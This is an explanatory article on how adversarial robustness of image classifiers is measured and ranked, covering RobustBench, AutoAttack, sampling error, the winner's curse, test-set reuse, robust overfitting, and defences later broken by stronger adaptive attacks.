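# Leaderboard bias and benchmark overfitting in adversarial robustness research, and the case for reporting several benchmarks

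## How robustness is measured and how leaderboards rank models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could turn a classifier's right answer into a wrong one, and thousands of papers have followed. Many proposed defences that later turned out not to work. Because a reader can rarely tell from a paper alone whether a defence works, the field has come to rely on leaderboards, where one team runs the same test on everyone's models and ranks them by score.

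RobustBench is the most widely used leaderboard for robust image classifiers. A model's rank on it depends on one dataset, one limit on what the attacker may change and one set of attacks. *Leaderboard bias* is a systematic difference between the score or rank a model gets on a leaderboard and the one it would get on fresh data or other tests. *Benchmark overfitting* is improvement on one benchmark that does not carry over to other reasonable tests of the same property.

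### Adversarial examples and threat models

Let x be an image, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct class, and let f be a classifier that returns one score per class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls a change δ a successful adversarial perturbation if δ belongs to the set Δ of changes the attacker may make and the class with the highest score in f(x + δ) is not y. The altered image x + δ is then an adversarial example, and the set Δ is called the *threat model*. RobustBench also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

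Most work defines Δ by a maximum size ε, usually measured with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the customary ℓ∞ limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the limit is 4/255. The customary ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used 3 on ImageNet.

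Neither of the two CIFAR-10 threat models contains the other, so resistance to one does not guarantee resistance to the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

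Croce and colleagues took these limits, which are conventions, from earlier papers that had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that attacks outside the laboratory usually look quite different.

### Three measures of accuracy

The *true* robust accuracy of a model is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this number for a large network, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and exact methods do not scale. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

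From above, they attack. The share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks is its *empirical robust accuracy*. This figure can only be too high, since a better attack might break some of the images that survived. From below, they prove. A verifier tries to show, image by image, that no allowed change can alter the correct answer, and the share for which it succeeds is the *certified accuracy*. This figure can only be too low, because a proof may fail for an image that no attacker could break. Hence:

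certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

For one small network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists both a lower bound on robust accuracy, 32.24% provable, and an upper bound, 32.64% after attack. Out of 10,000 test images, 3,224 come with a proof, the network fails on 6,736, and only 40 remain undecided. This narrow gap comes with low accuracy on unaltered images, just 44.73%. The leading model on the same board has an upper bound of 73.71% and no certified lower bound. Croce and colleagues left lower bounds out of the ranking because they often fall far below a model's real robustness unless the model was trained with certification in mind, an approach called certified training.

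Common corruptions involve no attacker. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C consist of ordinary test images damaged by effects such as noise, blur and fog, in 15 types at five severities each. *Corruption accuracy* is the share of these images that a model classifies correctly, averaged over all types and severities. Robust accuracy measures the worst case instead, so a model can score well on corruptions and still fail under attack. In the documentation of the RobustBench software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a network with ordinary training at 73.46% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.00% under ℓ∞ attack. In a small test they report on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, the ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over all the corruptions, however, that kind of training improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

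### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

Nearly all the strong models on the attack boards come from *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists such attacks. In each training step, an attack on the current model searches for the allowed change to each image that most increases the model's loss (its measure of error), and the training software then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In symbols, the goal is to find weights θ that minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ in Δ. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trace the method to a one-step version from 2014 and a stronger multi-step version from 2017. More recent gains have come largely from adding synthetic images, up to 300 million for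 the current CIFAR-10 leader.

Making a model resistant to adversarial attacks lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found an average accuracy loss of 7.59 percentage points on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack used in training, is also the simplest way to test a model. It computes how the loss changes with each colour value, takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the allowed set if necessary, and repeats. Croce and Hein identified two reasons it can fail. First, its step size is fixed and may be badly chosen. Second, when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is rounded to zero, so the search has no direction to follow. This second failure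 is a form of *gradient masking*, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that leaves the user no settings to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
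- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so mere overconfidence no longer hides the gradient. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a wrong class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

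An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The attacks are combined because they break different images. For one 2019 defence, whose inventors had reported 58.6% robust accuracy, Croce and Hein measured 59.09% under APGD-CE, 33.61% under targeted APGD, 31.19% under FAB, 64.22% under Square Attack, and 29.35% under all four together.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. But it has become the usual final test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described it as the standard tool in September 2026.

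### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench keeps a separate board for each combination of dataset and threat model. It has ℓ∞ boards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNet, an ℓ2 board for CIFAR-10 only, and corruption boards for all three. Bunzel counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, 38 on the CIFAR-100 board, 30 on the ImageNet ℓ∞ board and 20 on the ℓ2 board. For ImageNet, the RobustBench team attacks a fixed random sample of 5,000 images because the full set of 50,000 would take too long.

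The leaderboard accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, but they concede that the exclusions can bias the leaderboard. Entrants also need a public paper and must share the model's weights, though not necessarily publicly, and the team runs the evaluation itself. The randomness in AutoAttack has little effect on the scores. Over four random seeds, each tested model's score had a standard deviation below 0.02 points.

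Two further safeguards deal with cases where AutoAttack is too weak. One is an automatic flag, raised when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so if it finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed, the gradients are probably misleading. The team introduced the flag after a model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack fell to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

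The other device is a column for the best known result, the lowest figure anyone has obtained for a model, and the board ranks models by it. The RobustBench team invites outsiders on its home page to submit *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for the particular defence under test, and regards them as a complement to AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, another evaluation has produced a lower figure than AutoAttack for 16 of the 98 models. The difference is under 0.4 points for twelve of these models and about 2 to 11 points for the other four.

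The choice of column changes which model ranks first. MeanSparse is an add-on that was applied to the leading model on RobustBench. The combination scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, against 73.71% for the model alone, so Bunzel, who uses the AutoAttack column, names it the most robust on the board. But an adaptive attack, which works around the add-on, lowers its score to 73.10%, so it ranks second on RobustBench. By that figure, the add-on brought no improvement. This comparison calls for a little caution because the board records no adaptive attack on the leading model. The ranking column mixes models that someone has attacked individually with models tested only with AutoAttack.

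### The standings in 2026

The figures below for the two CIFAR ℓ∞ leaderboards date from early April 2026. The rest come from the list of downloadable models in the software's documentation as of May 2026, which omits a few entries. WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers in their names give depth and width. Swin and DeiT are vision transformers.

| Board | Top model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust or corruption accuracy |
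|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ensemble of WideResNet-18-2 | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ensemble of WideResNet-18-2 | 79.93% | 71.08% |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT Base | 81.38% | 67.55% |

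These leading models date from between 2021 and 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same WideResNet-94-16 as number one on CIFAR-10. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, had recorded no change to the code behind the site since 31 March of that year.

Newer models have surpassed the RobustBench leaders but do not appear in its rankings. At a 2025 conference, Wu and colleagues reported vision transformers with AutoAttack accuracies of 74.97% on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ task, 86.06% on the ℓ2 task and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, all above the listed leaders. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy from a billion-parameter model, about eleven points above the top listed entry. The model ranked first on RobustBench is therefore not necessarily the best that anyone has built.

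### Comparing two rankings

A *rank reversal* occurs when model A beats model B on one benchmark but loses to it on another. *Kendall's tau* measures how closely two benchmarks' rankings agree. It is the number of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the number of rank reversals, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

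Four entries that appear on both of the CIFAR ℓ∞ boards make a worked example. The scores are RobustBench's best known figures.

| Entry | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| A: Better Diffusion Models, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 42.66% |
| B: Adaptive Smoothing | 68.06% | 38.72% |
| C: Decoupled Kullback-Leibler, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 39.18% |
| D: Better Diffusion Models, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 38.77% |

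The models rank A, B, C, D on CIFAR-10 and A, C, D, B on CIFAR-100. Four models make six pairs. A stays ahead of the other three and C stays ahead of D, so four pairs keep their order. B drops behind C and D, so two pairs reverse. Tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

A tau of 0.33 means that two thirds of the pairs agree, and a tau of 0.9 would mean 95%. With only four models, a tau of 0.33 is weak evidence of how well the rankings agree, since 9 of the 24 possible orderings would give a value at least that high. Some margins are also tiny. B loses to D by 0.05 points, which is five images out of 10,000. The two columns also describe different models, because a network trained for ten classes cannot sort images into a hundred. Only the training recipe carries over, and only roughly. For example, C's training used 20 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100.

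### Four things called overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model has fitted its training images too closely and does worse on images it has not seen. Writers on leaderboards also use the word for at least four other problems. Each has its own remedy, and a study that reveals one may not reveal the others. These studies all change one part of the test and keep the rest as constant as possible.

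| Fitted to | How it can come about | What a study has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The test images | Researchers keep whichever variants do best on the same images year after year, or the training data include near-copies of them | The images: collect new ones by the original procedure |
| The attack set | A defence stops the four attacks in AutoAttack while adversarial examples still exist | The attack: run a longer or adaptive one on the same images, under the same limit |
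| The corruption set | Distortions used in training resemble the 15 types in the test | The corruptions: apply new types to the same pictures |
| The dataset and its settings | Researchers tune a recipe to one dataset, one ε and one kind of network | The dataset or the threat model: retrain or re-test the models and compare the rankings |

Evidence about attacks is the easiest to interpret. If a new attack finds an adversarial example that earlier attacks missed within the same perturbation limit, the old score was too high. A certificate proves a lower bound on robust accuracy. The small network with 32.24% provable accuracy, for example, can lose at most another 0.40 points to future attacks within that limit.

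A lower score on new images, corruptions or datasets does not by itself show overfitting, because the new test may be harder. Testing for overfitting requires comparing many models to see whether those that gained most on the old test also gain on the new one. Croce and colleagues made such a comparison early on, running their collection of CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of images gathered to match the original test set, and on CINIC-10, which draws on a different image source. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 clearly correlated with robust accuracy on these variants. This is evidence against wholesale overfitting to the test images, though closely ranked models near the top could still change order even when scores correlate across the whole collection.

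In May 2022 the RobustBench team added ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 more realistic corruptions that account for scene geometry, reasoning that existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. The ImageNet corruption leaderboard still sorts its entries by ImageNet-C.

Model rankings may depend on the dataset and its settings. WideResNets lead the CIFAR leaderboards for robustness to attacks, while transformers lead the ImageNet one. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data, and made transformers win on CIFAR-10 too by adding synthetic images and changing the training recipe. The best value of one training parameter, which weighs robustness against ordinary accuracy, was 5 for WideResNets in earlier work and 3 for their transformer. So a ranking of architectures can partly reflect how long researchers have had to tune each one's settings. Moving from CIFAR-10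 to ImageNet also changes the images, the number of classes and ε together, so a rank reversal between the two leaderboards cannot by itself show which of these caused it.

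## What sampling error and repeated testing do to a ranking

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is measured on 10,000 test images, and another 10,000 from the same source would give a slightly different figure. This sampling error limits how finely a leaderboard can rank models. It also inflates the top score, because the top model usually owes part of its score to chance. When researchers look at test scores while still designing a model, the test set can gradually become less reliable as a check.

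### The standard error of robust accuracy

Let p be the share of all images of the relevant kind on which a model withstands a given attack. Each test image is then like the toss of a biased coin. It counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, and the variance of the result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent images divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and p, is therefore

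√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a robust accuracy of 70% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.21/10,000) = 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, from 69.1% to 70.9%. The top score on the ImageNet leaderboard comes from 5,000 images and has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. The randomness in AutoAttack is negligible by comparison.

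If two models make their errors independently, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap between them is √2 × 0.46, or 0.65 points. A gap then has to reach about 1.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board has no error bars. In its top ten, the gaps between neighbours are 0.61, 1.51, 0.52, 0.38, 0.98, 0.77, 0.88, 0.33 and 0.42 points, and only the second is large enough. Lower down, the thirteen models from rank 40 to rank 52 are within one point of each other, between 57.81% and 56.82%.

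This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes the two models were tested on different images. They were tested on the same ones, and many images are easy for both or hard for both. Only the images on which exactly one model succeeds can show which is better. If these make up a share d of the test set, the standard error of the gap is very nearly √(d/n). Two independent models at 70% would disagree on 42% of images, which gives a standard error of 0.65 points again.

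Real models disagree less often. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found that an average pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, where independent errors would have given 62%. With 15% disagreement, the standard error of a gap on 10,000 images drops to 0.39 points, and four of the nine gaps in the top ten become significant. Robust models may agree more or less often than these. The top two on the board, which are the same network with and without an add-on, probably agree much more.

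A paired test can still fail to separate most of a top ten from the leader. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran one on the ten leading submissions to a machine-learning competition on Kaggle. They compared the first-placed submission with each of the other nine on 8,400 examples that were not used for the public ranking. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only the eighth- and ninth-placed submissions differed significantly from the first. Running the same test on RobustBench would require each model's result on each image. The leaderboard lists only totals, but anyone can download many of the models and attack them again to get those results.

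### The winner's curse

Suppose that 100 models all have a true robust accuracy of exactly 70%. Their measured scores will still differ. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model's expected score is about 71.15% and the bottom model's is about 68.85%, a spread of 2.3 points among equally robust models. The upward bias in the top model's score is called the *winner's curse*.

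The bias is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same images. An easy test set then raises all their scores together, and only the part of the error specific to each model affects which one wins. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, the winner's expected lead over its rivals' average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If the models score 70% and each pair disagrees on 15% of images, ρ is 0.64, and the expected excess for 100 models falls from 1.15 points to 0.69.

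| Equally good models | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, independent errors | In points, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.49 | 0.89 |

*All figures assume a true robust accuracy of 70% and 10,000 test images.*

It's not obvious which row fits RobustBench. Its 98 CIFAR-10 models range from 0% to 73.71%, and a model at 44% couldn't have come first by luck, so perhaps five or ten entries were real contenders. But the count should also include every unpublished variant that researchers would have submitted if it had scored best, and the leaderboard doesn't record those.

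Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on actual leaderboards and corrected for it. Their method is a form of bootstrap, which means that it imitates the drawing of new test sets by resampling the existing one:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the benchmark's N tasks, with replacement. They set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
2. Score and rank all the models on this sample.
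3. For each rank, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Average these differences over 5,000 samples and multiply by √(m/N), since a small sample is noisier than the full benchmark.

The result is the amount to subtract from the score at each rank. Smaller samples work better than full-size ones because the benchmark already contains chance gaps between equally good models. The noise in a full-size sample is only about as large as those gaps, while the noise in a smaller sample is much larger. The method allows any degree of correlation between models on the same task.

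Xu and colleagues applied it to 14 language-model benchmarks, none of which measures adversarial robustness. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, it lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Thirteen of the 173 systems had plausible ranks that overlapped at a common position, so the data could not separate them. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the leaders' estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

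The correction was largest on a set of 50 tasks and smallest on a set of 988. CIFAR-10 has twenty times as many test items as SWE-bench Verified, so corrections on a robustness board should generally be smaller. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on one half of each benchmark's tasks and re-scored them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after.

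### How a test set wears out

The bootstrap takes the set of models as given, so it doesn't correct for submissions tuned to the benchmark. Most statistical guarantees have the same limitation. If nobody used the n test images to choose the k models, a standard inequality limits the chance that any model's score is wrong by more than ε to 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For 98 models and 10,000 images, this gives 95% confidence that every score is within about 2.0 points of its true value. The guarantee lapses once a researcher keeps a change because it raised the test score, since the test images have then influenced the model.

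Blum and Hardt constructed an extreme case to show how much repeated testing can inflate a score. A contestant submits k lists of random guesses to a test with two classes and n hidden labels. By chance, about half the lists score slightly above 50%. The contestant combines those by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages. With 4,000 test labels and 1,000 random submissions, a rough calculation puts the final score at about 61%, although the contestant has learned nothing and would score 50% on new data. The error from this procedure grows like √(k/n), while the error for models fixed in advance grows like √((log k)/n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, the first expression is 0.32 and the second is 0.026.

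Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what contestants learn from the leaderboard. The organiser publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the contestant's previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a margin of 0.01 at most 100 times, so nearly all submissions return no new information, and a contestant can no longer collect guesses that are each slightly better than chance. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best published score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant behaves. They also gave a version that needs no preset margin, which publishes a score only if it beats the old one by more than one standard error in a paired comparison.

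On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, with only a few swaps in the top ten. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds.

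The Ladder depends on an organiser who keeps the labels secret. The CIFAR-10 test set is public, so a researcher can run AutoAttack on it privately as often as time and money allow. But Blum and Hardt point out that analysts in effect follow the Ladder voluntarily if they use the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best. They offer this as a reason heavy reuse sometimes does so little damage.

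### Evidence that reuse has done little harm

By 2018, researchers had been using CIFAR-10 for almost ten years and had chosen many models by their scores on its test set. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new images to see whether models would score as well on them. They took the images from the same archive as the originals, matched the mix of subjects within each class (such as the share of airplanes that were stealth bombers, the most common kind), followed the original labelling instructions and removed near-duplicates. They then tested 30 ordinary classifiers on the new images.

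Every model did worse, most by 4 to 10 points and the weakest by up to 15. But the order hardly changed, and the models with the highest original scores lost least. A line fitted to the results has a slope of 1.62, so a model that scored one point higher on the old images typically scored about 1.6 points higher on the new ones. If researchers had overfitted their models to the old test images, the slope should have been below 1. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to a small distribution shift between the two sets, and found no sign of overfitting from test set reuse.

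The new test set was too small to rank the best models reliably. At 90% accuracy, a score on 2,000 images has a standard error of 0.67 points, and the top ten models had differed by only 0.9 points on the old test. One of them fell four places, which may be noise. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same team, repeated the experiment on ImageNet. Mania and colleagues describe the overfitting found there and on CIFAR-10 as "limited to non-existent".

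Comparing scores on an old test set with scores on a newly collected one always mixes the effect of reusing the old set with that of distribution shift. Kaggle contests mostly avoid this problem, because the organisers usually split one test set at random, show contestants their scores on the public part and pick the winner on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 such contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The five contests with larger differences had very small test sets or splits that weren't random. Among the top tenth of submissions in the largest contests, any overfitting was about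 one point at most.

Overfitting from reuse is not quite zero. Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often gaps of the observed size would arise by chance, and found more big gaps than expected in most of the largest contests, especially among the top submissions. A point of inflation is harmless for judging whether a field is making progress, but it would be enough to reorder neighbours on RobustBench. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to guard against this overfitting. The CIFAR boards just meet that minimum, but the ImageNet ℓ∞ board has only 5,000.

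Later work fits the same pattern. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel during a contest. The research on automatic tuning reviewed in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) more often found that scores dropped from validation to test, especially on datasets of about 1,000 examples or fewer.

Mania and colleagues attribute part of this resilience to the similarity between models. Testing a thousand models that make nearly the same mistakes gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a calculation that ignores this similarity allows about 257,000 models before the risk that some score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the measured similarity quadruples that number. Both figures apply to models chosen without looking at the test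 results.

### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Adversarial training gives researchers an extra reason to look at the test set. In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, so the last version of the network is about as good as any. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then fell to 48.6% while performance on the training images kept improving. They called this *robust overfitting*. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet by the end of training. Robust overfitting is overfitting to the training images, and it would occur even if nobody looked at the test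 set.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the network that a researcher reports, can change robust accuracy by several points. The leading method at the time was TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. Its published 56.6% depended on stopping early, at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the test set. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it finished at 49.4%. When they gave plain adversarial training the same network, the same attack and the same freedom to stop early, it reached 57.7%. Most of TRADES's apparent advantage had therefore come from when training stopped. RobustBench now lists their early-stopped network at 53.42% and TRADES at 53.08%, a gap well within sampling error.

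Picking the checkpoint with the best test score is also a best-of-k selection, so the winner's curse applies. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. The checkpoint they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best there. Selecting on the test set therefore gained 0.2 points, compared with the 8 points gained by stopping early. This was one training run of one small network, but the result is plausible because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and so have similar sampling errors. Rice and colleagues still urged others to use a separate validation set.

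Differences in training settings threaten comparisons between methods more than sampling error or repeated testing does. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tabulated the settings behind 21 published methods and found only two that stopped training early. It also found that a slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can cut robust accuracy by more than 7%. When Pang, Yang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings, it set a new record under AutoAttack. A confidence interval around a leaderboard score doesn't account for these differences, because it applies only to one trained network and not to the method that produced it.

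### How far the theory carries over to robustness

The formulas above also apply to robust accuracy, because once an attack has run, each image is simply right or wrong. But they only describe how far a score may be from the model's accuracy *under the same attack* on more images of the same kind. If the attack is too weak, the score is too high, and testing more images will not reduce that error. The model whose score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the RobustBench team restarted Square Attack dropped by about 29 standard errors on the same test images.

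The main evidence on reuse comes from outside adversarial robustness. Recht and colleagues tested ordinary networks on unaltered images, and the Kaggle contests did not involve adversarial attacks. The early comparison of robust models on CIFAR-10.1 is consistent with these results, but robustness researchers can adapt to the attacks as well as the images, by revising a defence until the four attacks in AutoAttack stop working. The Ladder and the error bounds do not protect against this, because they treat the attack as part of the scoring rule. Croce and colleagues invited adaptive attacks from outsiders partly to prevent it. They also warned that some attacks may have become overfitted to particular defences, because for years inventors of new attacks had tested them on the same two public models per dataset.

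## Defences re-tested with stronger attacks

To test whether an attack was too weak, researchers run a stronger one on the same model and images, with the same perturbation limit. The new attack can only lower the model's empirical robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Since 2018, such re-tests have discredited dozens of published defences.

### How a defence comes to fit its test

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed an image classifier meant to resist attacks without adversarial training. It makes copies of the input at several resolutions, adds random noise to them and passes the stack to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network then score the classes, and an operation called CrossMax combines the scores so that one layer with an extreme score can't decide the outcome alone. CrossMax subtracts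 each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, does the same for each class across the layers, and then takes the third-highest value for each class.

The defence looked strong for two reasons. First, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it from the published code and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is five percentage points above the current RobustBench leader, although the model would have been ineligible for RobustBench because its output varies randomly. Second, its gradients looked meaningful. An attack that started from a blank image, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features, as often happens with robust models.

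But the gradients were a poor guide to how small changes to an image would affect the model's loss. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found a surface covered in spikes. Many of the spikes came from the random noise, and the surface became far smoother when they froze the noise. They also ran a unit test, in which they rebuilt the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack code on it. A sound attack would have succeeded every time, but this one succeeded 60% of the time.

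Their own attack is ordinary PGD with a few additions, and the accuracy fell with each one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average the gradient over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
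| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

*Accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.*

On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax made the largest difference. The attacker computes changes to the images using the simplified copy of the model, then applies them to the real model. These changes fool the real model too, so the adversarial examples already existed and CrossMax had only hidden the gradients that lead to them. With 100 images, each score has a standard error of three to five points, which is far too large to rank defences with similar scores but small enough to detect a drop of 51 points.

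A defence can end up fitted to AutoAttack without anyone intending it. Researchers try many designs and keep the ones that score well, and a design that hides its gradients can score as well as one with few adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's *obscurity* to an attack as its loss under the worst allowed changes minus the loss the attack causes. Expressed in accuracy, the obscurity of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence to AutoAttack is at least 51 points on CIFAR-10. Obscurity can only make a model look more robust than it is, whereas sampling error can shift its score in either direction.

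### Signs of gradient masking and ways around it

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients, and a way around each:

- The defence may contain a step with no usable derivative. The attacker then runs the real model forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image a little, the attacker can simply pretend that it does nothing. The technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
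- The defence may act at random, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).
- The defence may run a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the image in terms of new variables that the loop leaves alone, and searches over those.

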